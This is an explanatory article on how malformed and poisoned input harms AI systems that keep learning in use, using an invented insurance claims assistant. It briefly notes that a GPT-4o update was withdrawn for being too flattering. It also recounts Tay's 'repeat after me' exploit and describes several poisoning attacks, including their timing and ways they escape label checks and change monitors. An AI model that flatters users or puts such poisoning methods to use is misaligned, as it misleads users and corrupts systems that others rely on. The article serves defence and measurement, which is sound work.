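# Malformed Input in AI Systems That Keep Learning: Wrong Decisions, Input Restriction and Guardrails

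## What malformed input is and how a system that keeps learning is harmed by it

Malformed input is input that a computer system cannot read as a valid case of the kind it handles, such as a form with half its fields missing or a date of birth in the future. Any system that takes messages from the public receives some. In ordinary software, the result is usually an error message or one wrong answer. But some AI systems keep learning while people use them, because the messages they receive and the senders' reactions are used to train the next version. In such a system, a malformed message can harm the handling of its own case and, later, the handling of valid messages from other people.

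The running example is an invented insurer whose claims assistant uses a language model, a program trained on large amounts of text to interpret and produce text. The assistant receives 10,000 messages a day. It pays claims of up to $500 without human approval, passes larger ones to staff, and updates itself every night from the day's messages, payments and customer ratings.

A customer writes that a suitcase cost 380 new, that a wheel broke in transit, and that the claim is only for the repair, which costs 40. A faulty mail gateway strips the punctuation and cuts the message short, so the assistant receives "suitcase cost 380 new a wheel broke in tran". The only amount left is 380, which is under the limit, so the assistant pays $380 on a $40 claim. The customer gives the service five stars. That night, the update uses the message, payment and rating as an example of a well-handled claim,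 and the next version is slightly more likely to pay for a whole suitcase when a wheel breaks.

In *Putting Machine Learning into Production Systems*, Colyer describes an outage in a model that Google retrained daily on the previous day's queries. Without any attack or odd user input, a remote call that fetched one piece of data began to fail for some queries and returned −1, an error code. Because −1 was also a legal value for that field, everything looked normal. The error codes passed into the live data and then into the training data, and the model quickly learned to predict −1. Its performance fell for the affected queries.

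### Malformed input and false input

Whether an input is malformed depends on what the system is for. The insurer therefore needs a statement of intended purpose: a written account of which cases the assistant should handle, for whom and with what result. Measured against that statement, malformed claims come in five kinds:

- unreadable: a photograph of a receipt so blurred that no amount shows;
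- incomplete: "my phone broke, please pay", with no policy number, date or price;
- contradictory: a form that dates the damage to 3 May, with a repair invoice for the same damage from 28 April;
- out of range: a repair cost of minus 40 dollars;
- off purpose: a request for help with a job application.

The last kind is also called out-of-scope input. It may be clear and harmless, and another system might handle it well.

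The suitcase message was expensive because, although incomplete, it still contained an item, a cause and an amount. Schelter, Grafberger and colleagues observe in *Deequ* that machine learning systems typically rest on many unstated assumptions about their data, such as the scale of a number or whether a value can be missing, and that data which breaks these assumptions can cause a crash or a wrong prediction. A crash would have been better for the insurer, since somebody would have noticed it.

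A false claim is a different problem from a malformed one. Suppose a customer submits a form with a valid policy number, a plausible date and a $180 invoice for a repair that never took place. The claim is well formed, so no check for malformed input will stop it. The wider term "bad input" covers this case too, and means any input that the system should not decide on or should not learn from. An input can be fit to decide on but unfit to learn from. For example, the insurer may pay a loyal customer's late claim as a favour, which can be a sound decision but a poor example for the assistant to generalise from.

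### What changes when a system learns in use

In offline learning, developers train a model on a fixed collection of examples and then stop. In online learning the examples arrive in a stream and the system changes as they come in. Wang and Chaudhuri (2018), in *Data Poisoning Attacks against Online Learning*, use a standard rule for the change, applied to a simple classifier that sorts inputs into two groups:

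$$w_{t+1} = w_t - \eta_t\left(\nabla \ell(w_t,(x_t,y_t)) + \nabla \Omega(w_t)\right)$$

Here $w_t$ are the weights at step $t$, the numbers that determine the classifier's answers. The new example is an input $x_t$ with an attached answer $y_t$. The loss $\ell$ measures how badly the current weights do on that example, and $\Omega$ is a penalty that discourages large weights. The gradient $\nabla$ gives the direction in which these quantities rise fastest, so subtracting it moves the weights towards producing $y_t$ for $x_t$. The learning rate $\eta_t$ sets the size of the step and typically shrinks over time.

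The rule uses $y_t$ whether or not it is true. If the garbled message arrives with "pay the full price" attached, the weights move towards paying the full price. Each step also starts from the result of the previous one, so a change to a single example influences every later version, as Wang and Chaudhuri point out. They distinguish a semi-online setting, where people use only the final version, from a fully online one, where every version is used while learning continues. The claims assistant is fully online because each night's version pays the next day's claims. The total harm from a bad example is therefore the sum of its effects on every version until someone removes it or later examples outweigh it.

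For an audit, online learning means any change to a system's parameters, statistics or stored memory caused by data that arrives while the system is in use. An auditor of the claims assistant would have to check four places for such changes.

Learning most obviously changes the model's weights. The insurer retrains its model in nightly batches, and other companies update theirs more often, including the maker of the coding tool Cursor.

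Running statistics are simpler and easier to overlook. Suppose the assistant keeps an average cost for each type of damage and offers that average when a customer names no amount. After 50 wheel repairs averaging $40, the garbled claim is recorded as $380 and raises the average to 2,380 ÷ 51, or about $46.67. Although the language model has not changed, every customer who leaves out the amount for a wheel repair is now offered almost 17% more.

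A learned reward affects the assistant less directly. Developers can turn feedback signals (users' ratings, corrections or later behaviour) into training data, for example by training a second model to predict which answers users will rate highly and then training the assistant towards those answers. Customers tend to be happier with a $340 overpayment than with a correct refusal, so even sincere ratings can push the assistant towards overpaying. User ratings also played a part in the GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew in April 2025 because it had made the model too flattering.

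Malformed input can also do harm through stored memory and retrieved documents. The assistant may write notes on past cases and look them up when a similar claim arrives. A note such as "broken wheel: replace suitcase" then affects every claim for which it is retrieved, without changing any of the model's weights. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (Gipiškis, San Joaquin and colleagues, 2024) reports that models can be particularly sensitive to coherent outside text even when it conflicts with what they learned in training, and that a relatively small amount of false text can be enough to produce false answers.

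A conversation's context is separate from this kind of learning. It is the text of the current exchange, which a language model processes afresh for each reply. A model can pick up a new task from examples in its context, which is called in-context learning, but Gipiškis and colleagues note that its weights don't change. A customer who persuades the assistant mid-conversation that all wheels cost $380 may cause a bad decision, but the effect ends with the session unless the system saves transcripts to memory or feeds them to the nightly update. Many designs do one or the other, so it is worth finding out early where the transcripts go.

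### Wrong decisions, lasting changes and their causes

The wrong payment and the changed assistant are separate harms that need separate remedies. The payment involves one customer and one sum, and it leaves a record, so staff who spot it can ask for the $340 back. Recovering the money doesn't undo the update to the assistant. That change affects other customers' claims, where the messages are in order and a reviewer sees no reason to check twice. The assistant can also change without any wrong payment. If a clerk catches the garbled message and pays the correct $40, but the original text goes into the training data with "380" in it and the label "approved", the assistant may still make a mistake on a later claim.

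Different causes also produce different patterns of malformed input. The gateway fault is an accident, and such accidents tend to repeat in the same form. If the gateway damages 1% of messages, the assistant receives 100 damaged messages a day, and they may all push what it learns in the same direction. Errors from carelessness, such as a policy number typed into the amount field or a rating given without reading the reply, are usually more scattered, and some of their effects cancel out.

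In a poisoning attack, someone deliberately supplies data that makes a learning system worse or steers it towards a chosen error. Wang and Chaudhuri assume an attacker who knows the whole data stream, the training method and any defences, and who can alter a limited number of examples. They concede that this is a strong assumption, but defend it partly by arguing that secrecy is a poor form of security. The order of examples in a stream also matters, so such an attacker gains from choosing when to strike. A check that handles past accidental errors may work much less well against an attacker who is studying it.

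### Tay

The best-known story about a system learning from bad input is that of Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft launched on Twitter and other services on 23 March 2016. Within a day Tay was posting racist and sexist messages, and Microsoft took it offline. The evidence that hostile users taught Tay to be hateful is weaker than the story's fame suggests, though most retellings treat the incident as this kind of poisoning.

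According to Microsoft's *Learning from Tay's introduction* (2016), the company had built in "a lot of filtering", run user studies and stress-tested the bot, and it expected the system to improve through contact with more people. Then "a coordinated attack by a subset of people exploited a vulnerability in Tay". The company admitted "a critical oversight for this specific attack" but did not name the vulnerability or explain how Tay learned. Its shorter comments to the press suggested different causes. In one, quoted by DW, it blamed users for abusing Tay's "commenting skills". In another, it said "As it learns, some of its responses are inappropriate", which comes closer to blaming the learning.

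Much of Tay's worst output came from users who told it to "repeat after me", which made it repeat whatever they wrote. The Verge's *Twitter taught Microsoft’s AI chatbot to be a racist asshole* (2016) searched more than 96,000 of Tay's tweets and traced many of the nastiest to this command. A blogger at Exploring Possibility Space (2016) reconstructed the timing. Users of the message board 4chan had been baiting Tay since about 11:00 without, in the blogger's judgement, poisoning it. At about 16:50 someone stumbled on the command, and instructions appeared on the board five minutes later. The blogger first wrote that the repeated phrases had entered Tay's language system for later use, but withdrew the claim after looking for examples and finding none. Because the blogger had no access to Tay's code, the failed search does not rule out that Tay learned from the phrases.

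Tay gave some offensive replies without being prompted to offend. When asked whether the comedian Ricky Gervais was an atheist, it answered that Gervais had "learned totalitarianism from adolf hitler, the inventor of atheism". A report in the AI Incident Database cites this reply as an example of Tay absorbing what trolls taught it, and O'Reilly's *Chatbots Breaking Bad* also says that Tay internalised offensive language. The reply is weak evidence for either claim. According to New America's *The Perfect Tweetstorm*, Tay's developers built it from public data and comedians' writing, so Tay could have clumsily combined those words before any troll wrote to it. Tay also called feminism a "cancer" and said it loved feminism within the same 15 hours, which does not look like steady drift in one direction.

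It is unclear what learning would have meant for Tay. On launch day, Fortune (2016) reported that Tay would become smarter as more people talked to it and would record conversations to tailor its speech to specific people. Learning from everyone could carry one user's abuse into another user's conversation, but tailoring alone need not. Tay is therefore good evidence that one overlooked command can produce many bad outputs in an afternoon, but poor evidence about lasting change. Microsoft's logs might settle the question.

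A smaller case, which the same blogger quotes from an online forum, is more convincing on that point. It is an anecdote, but the developer who told it had the logs. The developer's chatbot turned racist a day or two after going live, and the developer used the logs to trace the change to one particularly hostile user. Months later the bot had improved but still occasionally made racist remarks.

### Where to intervene, and in what order

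The insurer could have stopped the suitcase error at three points. The first is before the decision, when an input guardrail can check each message and pass it, reject it or send it to staff. A message that breaks off mid-word could reasonably be sent to staff. A guardrail can turn away a valid input, which is called a false rejection, or let a bad one through, which is called a miss.

A learning filter controls whether the system also learns from an input it has already accepted for a decision. Here the filter might keep all automatic payments out of learning until someone has compared a sample of them with the original invoices.

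Before an update goes live, the insurer can run the new version on a held-out test set, which contains trusted cases with known answers that the system never learns from. If one of those cases is a broken wheel that should be paid at $40, a version that pays $380 should not reach customers. If it does, the insurer needs a rollback, which is a return to an earlier saved version.

The builder first measures how often malformed messages change a single decision and how far they can move what the system learns. These figures are needed to decide how strict the checks should be. The next step is to restrict input to the intended purpose, so that the guardrail has something definite to check against. The builder can then construct the guardrail, decide what the system may learn from, test the guardrail before relying on it, and set up the routine for releasing and reversing updates. An auditor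 of a live system can follow the same order but should first confirm that a saved earlier version exists, because every night of learning without one makes the damage harder to undo.

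## Measuring how malformed input changes a single decision

To measure the immediate harm alone, the insurer needs a copy of the claims assistant that cannot learn. Otherwise the test messages change the assistant, which may alter its later decisions. The insurer must turn off the copy's nightly update and also stop it from updating its average repair costs and saving notes. If an outside company supplies the language model, the insurer should use the same model version for the whole test.

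### The paired-input test

The test compares the assistant's decisions on two versions of the same case that differ only in form. The insurer would proceed as follows:

1. Draw 500 closed claims at random for which staff have established the right outcome from invoices. The assistant's own past decisions can't serve as answers, because they may contain the errors that the test should find.
2. Make an altered copy of each claim, using one kind of damage.
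3. Run the original, the original again and the altered copy, each from the same saved state.
4. Count the claims on which the altered copy gets a different decision from the first run of the original. Then count those on which the two runs of the original disagree.

The insurer should define beforehand what counts as a different decision. A change between paying a claim, refusing it and passing it to staff clearly counts, as does a change of more than a dollar or so in the amount, but a change only in the wording of the reply does not.

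For typing errors, the insurer can use the method from Brom and Weigang (2026), *Confidence Is Not a Promise*, which damages 5%, 10% or 20% of the words by hitting a neighbouring key or by deleting, doubling or transposing letters. Other sets of 500 copies can have stray spaces and line breaks, an irrelevant email signature, or mixed units, such as parts priced in dollars and labour in cents. The insurer should also make a separate set for faults it has already seen, by running the claims through the gateway fault that cut off the suitcase message. Having a language model rewrite the claims is convenient but makes the result harder to interpret, because paraphrasing can itself improve accuracy, according to *perturber* (2026), a description of a tool for such edits.

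Someone must check that each edit leaves the right answer unchanged. Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *Brittlebench*, accept an edit only if it neither changes the expected answer nor removes information needed to reach it. Edits that delete a field usually fail this condition. If the repair cost is deleted, the assistant can't know that the invoice says $40, so the right decision is no longer to pay $40 but to ask for the figure or refer the claim to staff. The insurer should therefore score missing fields separately, against a new set of answers. Missing information can greatly reduce accuracy. *How user framing affects medical AI reliability* describes medical tests in which every model became less accurate when essential data was missing, most of all without examination findings or test results.

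### Subtracting ordinary randomness

A language model usually picks its words partly at random, so the same message can lead to different decisions on different runs. *AutoOnboarder* (2026) contains an extreme example, from an agent that either submits a form or halts. Across three repeats of the process that prepares it for its task, the agent submitted 18, 37 and 2 of the 39 valid cases. If someone had altered the forms between repeats, they could have mistakenly attributed the whole difference to the alteration.

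Suppose that 35 of the insurer's 500 altered claims get a different decision, and that 10 of the 500 change when nothing was altered. The excess rate is

$$\hat{e} = \frac{35}{500} - \frac{10}{500} = 0.07 - 0.02 = 0.05,$$

or 5 percentage points. Its standard error, treating the two counts as independent, is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.07 \times 0.93}{500} + \frac{0.02 \times 0.98}{500}} \approx 0.013.$$

A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way, from about 2.4 to 7.6 points. Some unstable claims will change in both comparisons, which narrows the interval. If all 10 were also among the 35, the interval would be 3.1 to 6.9 points. The excess rate applies only to messages with this kind of damage. With 100 such messages a day, the insurer should expect about five extra changed decisions, not 5% of all 10,000.

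The subtraction has a weakness on borderline claims. Let the assistant pay a certain claim with probability $p$ in its original form and $q$ in its altered form. Two runs of the original disagree with probability $2p(1-p)$, while the original and the altered copy disagree with probability $p(1-q) + q(1-p)$. The difference between these is

$$(q-p)(1-2p).$$

If the assistant almost never pays the original claim, $p$ is near 0 and the difference is close to $q$, so the test captures nearly the whole effect. But if $p$ is one half, the difference is zero however far the damage moves $q$. The simple test can therefore miss real harm on claims where the assistant's decision varies from run to run.

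More runs solve this problem but take more computation. In *The Illusion of Robustness*, Zhang, Koyejo and Yang (2026) ran each question 20 times without irrelevant text and 20 times with it, and compared how often the answer was right. Even these frequencies differ a little by chance, so averaging the sizes of the differences would show an effect even if the irrelevant text had none. The researchers estimated how much of the average was due to chance by resampling the runs without irrelevant text, then subtracted that amount. The insurer could run all 500 claims three times and reserve the 20 runs per version for claims whose decision changed at least once, plus a random sample of the rest.

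### Weighting the errors by cost

A changed decision isn't always a worse one. Suppose that, of the 35 changes, 28 turned a right decision into a wrong one and 7 did the opposite, leaving 21 more wrong decisions than before. The insurer can price each kind of error and compare the two sets of decisions with the known answers. The unit costs here are invented:

| Wrong decision | Cost each | Original claims | Altered claims | Extra cost |
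|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Overpayment | $200 | 8 | 16 | $1,600 |
| Refusal of a valid claim | $120 | 5 | 8 | $360 |
| Needless referral to staff | $6 | 15 | 25 | $60 |

The damage adds $2,020 over 500 claims, or about $4 per damaged message. Needless referrals make up almost half of the additional errors but only 3% of the additional cost, so a remedy that replaces overpayments with referrals would be worthwhile even if it increased the total number of errors. Randomness affects both columns equally on average, so its effect doesn't need to be subtracted separately. The total is still quite uncertain because there are so few overpayments.

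### Evidence from patients' messages

In *The Medium is the Message*, Gourabathina, Gerych and colleagues (2025) applied this kind of test to medical advice. They used 61 cancer cases, with patient summaries written by GPT-4, and 147 health questions from Reddit. Each case had nine altered versions. Some had only surface changes, such as typing errors, stray spaces, exclamation marks or all capitals. Others made the patient sound hesitant or dramatic, or swapped or removed the patient's gender where it was medically irrelevant. Four models, including GPT-4, answered each version three times. The researchers compared whether the answers advised managing at home, seeing a clinician, or having a test or referral, and subtracted the changes that also occurred when they reran the original.

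Advice on managing at home was the least stable. Beyond the ordinary variation, typing errors changed it in 7.0% of cases, stray spaces in 6.4% and dramatic language in 12.9%. Advice on seeing a clinician changed less often, in 3.1% of cases with typing errors and 0.9% with stray spaces.

Averaged over all the edits, the models also wrongly reduced care on the home-management question in about 4% more cases, telling patients to stay at home when clinicians would have referred them onwards. Overall accuracy on these written messages did not change, so a test that measured only accuracy would have missed the harm. An insurer could have the same problem if damaged messages caused more wrongful refusals but reduced overpayments by the same number.

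After the researchers inserted stray spaces, the models made about 7% more errors for female patients than for male patients. Several of the edits changed the advice on home management more often for men, but the models more often wrongly told women to stay at home. Gaps also appeared when the researchers removed the gender markers and grouped patients by the gender that each model guessed. However, the men and women in the data had different complaints, which may explain some of the gap. The evidence on other groups is indirect, because the researchers used typing errors and stray spaces to represent patients with limited English or little technical skill, and no such patients wrote the messages.

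The insurer should still compare groups, such as customers who write in a second language, though this takes more claims than the overall test. With only 50 pairs from one group, the same 5-point excess would be uncertain by about 8 points either way.

### Whether newer models are less sensitive

Before these medical tests, in 2023, Sclar and colleagues changed only formatting, such as separators, capital letters and spacing, in prompts, the text that tells a model what to do. Accuracy shifted by as much as 76 percentage points, according to Zhang and colleagues' summary. In the same year, Shi and colleagues found that irrelevant information substantially lowered accuracy on arithmetic problems. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026) describes a later test of Llama-2-70B-chat that found a gap of 45 points between the best and worst wording of a prompt.

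Irrelevant text now has much less effect on average scores. When Zhang and colleagues put about 10,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) of meaningless letter strings before exam questions, GPT-5.5's accuracy moved by at most 0.9 points on any of four question sets, and GPT-5.4's by at most 2.1. Accuracy on individual questions changed more, but gains on some offset losses on others. On one set, accuracy on the worst-affected tenth of questions fell by an average of 10 points with GPT-5.5 and 26 with GPT-5.4. Which questions were affected with one model had almost no relation to which were affected with another, so the insurer can't reuse an old list of fragile claims after changing models.

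Typing errors are another matter. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning*, damaged one word in ten and averaged accuracy over four sets of reading, common-sense and arithmetic questions:

| Model | Original text | Neighbouring-key errors | Swapped letters |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-4o | 87.8% | 79.8% | 81.8% |
| GPT-5.4, reasoning off | 90.8% | 81.5% | 85.8% |
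| GPT-5.4, high reasoning | 90.5% | 75.8% | 81.8% |

GPT-5.4 lost about as much as the older GPT-4o, and more with reasoning on. Some of this loss may come from lost information rather than sensitivity to form. If a swap turns 38 into 83, no reader can recover the original number. When four smaller models had answered an arithmetic problem correctly, damaging a number made their answer wrong 77% of the time, compared with 33% for other damage. Insurance claims are similar, because the amount often appears only once.

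Romanou and colleagues, who checked that their edits kept the needed information, report smaller losses from typing errors alone, roughly 2% for Claude Opus 4.5 on one broad exam. They also measured the most harmful word-level edit on each exam, which might be a typing error, a deleted word or a split word. On average, that edit lowered scores by 6.5 points for Claude Opus 4.5, 9.3 for GPT-5 and 7.1 to 9.4 for six open models. Padding the prompt with spaces, line breaks or quotation marks lowered the two commercial models' scores by less than 2 points, but the open models' scores by between 5 and 22. These figures are upper limits because each test was run only once, so ordinary randomness could not be subtracted.

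The closest match to the claims assistant is Brom and Weigang's test of models that choose among listed options and give each a probability. The inputs were short requests to a digital assistant. Typing errors, alone or mixed with other damage, lowered the commercial model Jev's score by 0.7 to 2.2 points. They lowered the score of the open model Laya, in a version Brom and Weigang had trained for the task, by 2.4 to 5.7 points.

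The effect of layout and irrelevant text has therefore shrunk, at least in the strongest models' averages, but the effect of typing errors probably hasn't shrunk much. The 76-point shift was the largest that Sclar and colleagues found, so comparing it with recent figures, most of which are averages, exaggerates the improvement. The results on reasoning also conflict. A little reasoning sharply reduced GPT-5.4's instability under irrelevant text, but high reasoning made the model worse with typing errors. Step-by-step answers reduced Claude Opus 4.5's loss from word-level edits only from 2.8 to 2.4 points. Because these results conflict and newer models have since been released, the insurer should trust its own test at the settings it uses.

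### Correcting the input

Correction is attractive because the customer doesn't have to do anything, but it has a poor record. Zhu and colleagues tried several methods on Llama-3.1-8B, a small model, with 100 questions per condition. A spell-checker recovered 30% of the lost accuracy on reading questions with neighbouring-key errors. With swapped letters it reduced accuracy further, because it often replaced the damaged word with a real but wrong one. Asking the model to repair the text first cut accuracy on the reading questions from 73% to 13%, because the model rewrote parts of the passage that the answer depended on. A much larger model did the repair better but fully restored accuracy in only one of four conditions.

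They also built a tool that found and corrected damaged words using only the damaged text. It was fairly good at finding them, but restored the original word only 67% to 70% of the time. Its confident mistakes did more harm than the original damage, because a garbled word at least shows that something is wrong. It could not handle damaged numbers at all, because a number with swapped digits, such as 83 instead of 38, still looks valid.

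Silent correction causes errors when it turns a doubtful message into a plausible one. In the suitcase message, a spell-checker might complete "tran" to "transit". The message would still contain only the price of the suitcase, but the broken word that should have sent it to staff would be gone. The customer never sees the correction and can't object to it. If the insurer keeps only the corrected text, it also loses the evidence that its gateway is failing.

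Rewriting can also mislead the staff who review a claim. In *The MedPerturb Dataset* (Gourabathina, Hao and colleagues, 2025), medical students read either original case descriptions or versions that GPT-4 had turned into dialogues or summaries. The students recommended more home care and fewer tests and referrals when they read the rewritten versions. Some of this difference may come from details that the rewriting lost or played down, which is a good reason to show reviewers the original message next to any corrected one.

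The insurer can safely remove doubled spaces, and convert cents to dollars if the customer has stated the unit. It can correct a policy number if exactly one customer record matches the name, address and remaining digits. It should not guess an amount, a date, a currency or the item that a price belongs to.

### Asking again or declining to decide

When the customer knows the missing fact, asking is usually better than guessing. The question should be open, such as "How much did the repair cost?" If the assistant asks "Was the repair $380?", a hurried customer may simply say yes. Asking takes time and some customers will give up, so the assistant should ask once about the field it needs and pass the claim to staff if the reply is still unclear.

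There is little direct evidence on how well asking questions protects against malformed input. In a separate experiment, Gourabathina and colleagues let models question a simulated patient before making a diagnosis. The edits lowered accuracy by 7.6 points in these conversations and by 7.5 when the model read a plain case description, so questioning gave no protection. But the simulated patient was another language model that could use only the case description, whereas a real customer can look at the receipt again.

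Declining to decide means passing the case to a person, often when the probability the model assigns to its decision falls below a threshold. Brom and Weigang set thresholds on clean text so that at least 95% of the automatic decisions would be right, using a method that should fail in no more than 5% of trials. On text with typing errors or mixed damage, Jev's thresholds failed too often in 9 of 12 conditions, with failure rates of 13% to 81%. In a search for the most harmful typing error, a single error changed the trained Laya model's decision on 27.5% of 200 Portuguese requests. Typing errors overturned even high-confidence decisions, and the median probability of the overturned decisions had been 0.9999 before the damage.

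The threshold therefore has to come from messages that resemble real traffic, including damaged ones. Adding damaged examples to the offline training data also helps. In Portuguese, this recovered about half of the accuracy Laya had lost to noise, without lowering accuracy on clean text.

Declining the least certain requests avoids many errors at first, but the benefit per review soon falls. On clean Portuguese requests, sending the least certain tenth to people removed 32 of Jev's 53 errors, at about three reviews per avoided error. The next tenth took about six reviews per avoided error with Jev and 25 with the trained Laya. At $6 a review, avoiding one of Jev's errors costs about $18 in the first tenth and $36 in the second. Reviewing both tenths would be worthwhile if each error were a $200 overpayment, but only the first would be if it were a $20 one.

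The insurer can test any remedy by running the same pairs through the assistant again with the remedy switched on. The unaltered originals matter as much as the damaged copies in this rerun, because a corrector that changes undamaged messages, or a threshold that sends most of them to staff, may do more harm than the errors it prevents.

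## Estimating how far bad input can move what the system learns

The paired-input test uses a copy that can't learn, so it doesn't measure the harm caused when damaged messages enter the nightly update. That harm depends on how much each input changes the system, how unusual the bad inputs are, and what arrives before and after them. Nobody can calculate it in advance for a language model, but the calculation is easy for a running average and explains much of what happens in larger systems.

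### A running average

Suppose the insurer wants its average repair cost to follow current prices, so it gives recent claims more weight. After a claim with cost $x$, the average $m$ becomes

$$m \leftarrow (1-a)m + ax.$$

The step size $a$ is the weight of the newest claim in the updated average. With $a = 0.01$, the newest claim has 1% of the weight and everything before it has 99%.

Let the average stand at 100 dollars when a fault starts dropping decimal points, so that claims for 10.00 arrive as claims for 1,000. The first one raises the average to 99 + 10 = 109. After $n$ of them in a row, the average is

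$$m_n = 1000 - 900 \times 0.99^n.$$

The average passes 150 at the sixth bad claim, reaching 152.7. If the insurer caps every cost at 200 before averaging, the formula becomes $200 - 100 \times 0.99^n$, and it takes 69 bad claims in a row to push the average past 150.

If bad claims instead arrive as a steady share $p$ of the total, and honest ones average 100, the average settles near $100(1-p) + px$. Setting this equal to 150 gives

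$$p = \frac{50}{x - 100},$$

or about 5.6% for bad claims of 1,000 and 50% for bad claims capped at 200. The cap has a cost when some honest claims are large. If 5% of honest claims cost 400 and the average is 100, capping at 200 lowers the average to 90.

A long honest record gives no protection against a burst of bad claims, because the rule keeps the past only as a single number. Six bad claims do the same damage after a million honest ones as after a hundred. Recovery is slow because each later claim of 100 removes only 1% of the remaining error. The error takes 69 such claims to halve and 235 to fall below 5. A plain average over all past claims follows the same rule with a step of $1/n$ at the $n$th claim. Once it has a long history, it is harder to move, but it also recovers and follows real price changes more slowly.

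A smaller step doesn't reduce the total harm from a bad claim if nobody intervenes. With a step of 0.01, one claim of 1,000 raises the average by 9. If the assistant offers the average to one customer after each new claim, the overpayments are 9, 8.91, 8.82 and so on, for a total of 900. With a step of 0.001, the average rises by only 0.9 but takes ten times as long to recover, so the total is again 900. The smaller step does give staff more time to catch the error before most of the money is lost. If they find and remove it after 100 claims, the insurer has lost about 571 dollars with the larger step and 86 with the smaller one.

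### From an average to a classifier

The running average is a simple case of online gradient descent. The loss $\frac{1}{2}(m-x)^2$ has gradient $m - x$, so a step of size $a$ gives $m - a(m-x)$, which is the rule above. Each input moves the average in proportion to its distance from the current average, so at the start a claim of 1,000 moves it nine times as far as a claim of 200.

The classifiers that Wang and Chaudhuri attack use a different loss, $\log(1 + e^{-y\,w \cdot x})$. The label $y$ is 1 or −1, and the classifier gives its answer by the sign of the score $w \cdot x$. Leaving aside the penalty on large weights, one step changes the weights by

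$$\Delta w = \eta\,\frac{y\,x}{1 + e^{y\,w \cdot x}}.$$

The factor $1/(1 + e^{y\,w \cdot x})$ lies between 0 and 1, so an example can't move the weights by more than $\eta$ times its length. Limiting the size of inputs therefore limits each step, much as the cap does for the average. Wang and Chaudhuri force every feature into the range from −1 to 1, and their attacks are limited to that range.

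The factor also depends on how well the label fits the current score. If $y\,w \cdot x$ is 4, the classifier already agrees confidently with the label, and the factor is 0.018. If it is −4, the classifier confidently disagrees, and the factor is 0.982. A wrong label on a clear case is so harmful because, with these scores, it moves the weights about 55 times as far as an expected label on an input vector of the same length.

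How much later inputs undo the damage depends on how much they have in common with the bad one. The step above changes the score of another input $x'$ in proportion to $x \cdot x'$. If the two inputs share no features, this product is zero, so the bad example doesn't affect $x'$, and training on $x'$ afterwards doesn't repair anything. Training on an honest claim for a broken wheel would strongly counteract a bad wheel claim, because the system now gives the honest claim's correct label a lower probability. Training on a claim for a stolen phone might barely counteract it. A second bad wheel claim adds to the damage, though each repetition adds less as the system gives its label a higher probability.

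Bad input can also undo what a system learned from good data long before. *PACOL* (Liu and Ditzler, 2023) attacks image classifiers that learn one task after another. Inserting a few mislabelled examples from an old task while the model is learning a new one can make it forget the old task. The attack also works without false labels or old data. The attacker slightly alters images from the new task so that their gradient resembles the one mislabelled old images would produce. An auditor who inspects only the images and their labels would find nothing mislabelled.

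### When bad inputs do the most damage

Wang and Chaudhuri's attacker tries to maximise $f(w_T)$, the error of the final classifier, in the semi-online setting, and $\sum_t f(w_t)$, the summed error of all versions, in the fully online setting. The experiments used streams of 400 examples from four datasets, including handwritten digits and spam, and started with pretrained classifiers. Without an attack, accuracy was above 90%.

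The best time to attack depended on the setting and the learning rate. When only the final version of the model counted and the learning rate was constant or fell slowly, the attacks altered examples near the end of the stream, where few unaltered examples remained to correct the errors. When every version counted, the attacks focused on the beginning or spread their changes out, because an early error affects more versions. When the learning rate fell rapidly, the attacks focused on the beginning in both settings, because later examples had too little weight to correct the errors.

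Learners with rapidly falling learning rates were the most vulnerable, and the semi-online setting was easier to attack than the fully online one. Wang and Chaudhuri suggest, but did not test, that methods are safest when no version of the model depends heavily on a few examples, for instance because recent weights are averaged. Reversing labels did less harm than altering inputs with knowledge of the stream, which is mildly reassuring about accidental errors, since nobody has optimised them to do harm. The streams were short and the classifiers linear, so the findings about timing probably apply to other systems better than the effect sizes do.

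An attacker who knows the whole stream also knows the future, which is unrealistic. Zhang, Zhu and Lessard (2019), in *Online Data Poisoning Attacks*, remove this assumption by treating poisoning as a control problem, like steering a vehicle through unpredictable wind. At each step the attacker sees the current model $\theta_t$ and the next honest input $z_t$, replaces the input with $a_t$, and pays a cost

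$$g_t = \lambda\,g_{\text{nef}}(\theta_t) + g_{\text{per}}(z_t, a_t).$$

The term $g_{\text{nef}}$ measures how far the model is from where the attacker wants it, and $g_{\text{per}}$ measures how much the attacker changed the input. The weight $\lambda$ sets their relative importance. The attacker minimises the expected value of $\sum_t \gamma^t g_t$, where the discount $\gamma$ is slightly below 1, so later terms count less.

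Because future inputs are unknown, the attacker estimates their distribution from those seen so far. One method uses this estimate to plan several steps ahead, carries out only the first step, and then plans again. Another learns a policy by trial and error (reinforcement learning). In a test with two clusters of numbers, the quantity the attacker tries to minimize totalled 3,643 over 500 steps with no attack, 3,372 for a greedy attacker who considered only the current step, 1,265 with planning, and 1,256 for an attacker who knew the entire future. Planning also matched the all-knowing attacker on all seven real tasks in which it could look 80 steps ahead, while the greedy attack barely improved on doing nothing.

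The planned attacks made large changes early, then small ones to hold the model in place. A monitor that checks only for large changes could miss an attack that began before the monitoring did. The mathematical guarantee is much weaker than the experimental results. It limits the attacker's loss from not knowing the true distribution to $\gamma C\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)^2$, where $C$ is the highest cost of a step and $\varepsilon$ is the error in the estimated distribution. With $\gamma = 0.99$, this limit is smaller than the worst possible total cost only if $\varepsilon$ is below about 0.01. In this setup, the attacker can also alter every input, at a cost. An ordinary customer of the insurer can't do that, though someone who controlled the mail gateway could.

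### An early demonstration on a spam filter

Nelson, Barreno and colleagues (2008), in *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter*, attacked SpamBayes, a widely used filter that learned from users' email. For each word, SpamBayes compares the fraction of spam messages that contain it, $s$, with the fraction of legitimate messages that contain it, $h$. The word's raw spam score is

$$\frac{s}{s + h}.$$

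The filter adjusts the score for rare words and combines the scores of the most telling words in a message.

An attacker sends a spam filter messages packed with ordinary words. Users or the filter label the messages as spam, and the next retraining gives those words higher spam scores, so the filter starts blocking legitimate mail. Checking the labels wouldn't reveal the attack, because they are all correct.

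The filter's training set contained 10,000 messages, half of them spam. Adding 101 attack messages, about 1%, made the filter so inaccurate that most users would have gained nothing from keeping it on. One version of the attack used an English dictionary of 98,568 words, and a more effective one used 90,000 common words from online discussion groups, including slang and misspellings.

The 1% figure understates the attack's size, as Nelson and colleagues acknowledge. When attack messages made up 2% of the total, they contained six to seven times as many words as all the original mail, or more than 85% of the combined text. A limit on message length would have hindered this version, though an attacker could have spread the words over more messages.

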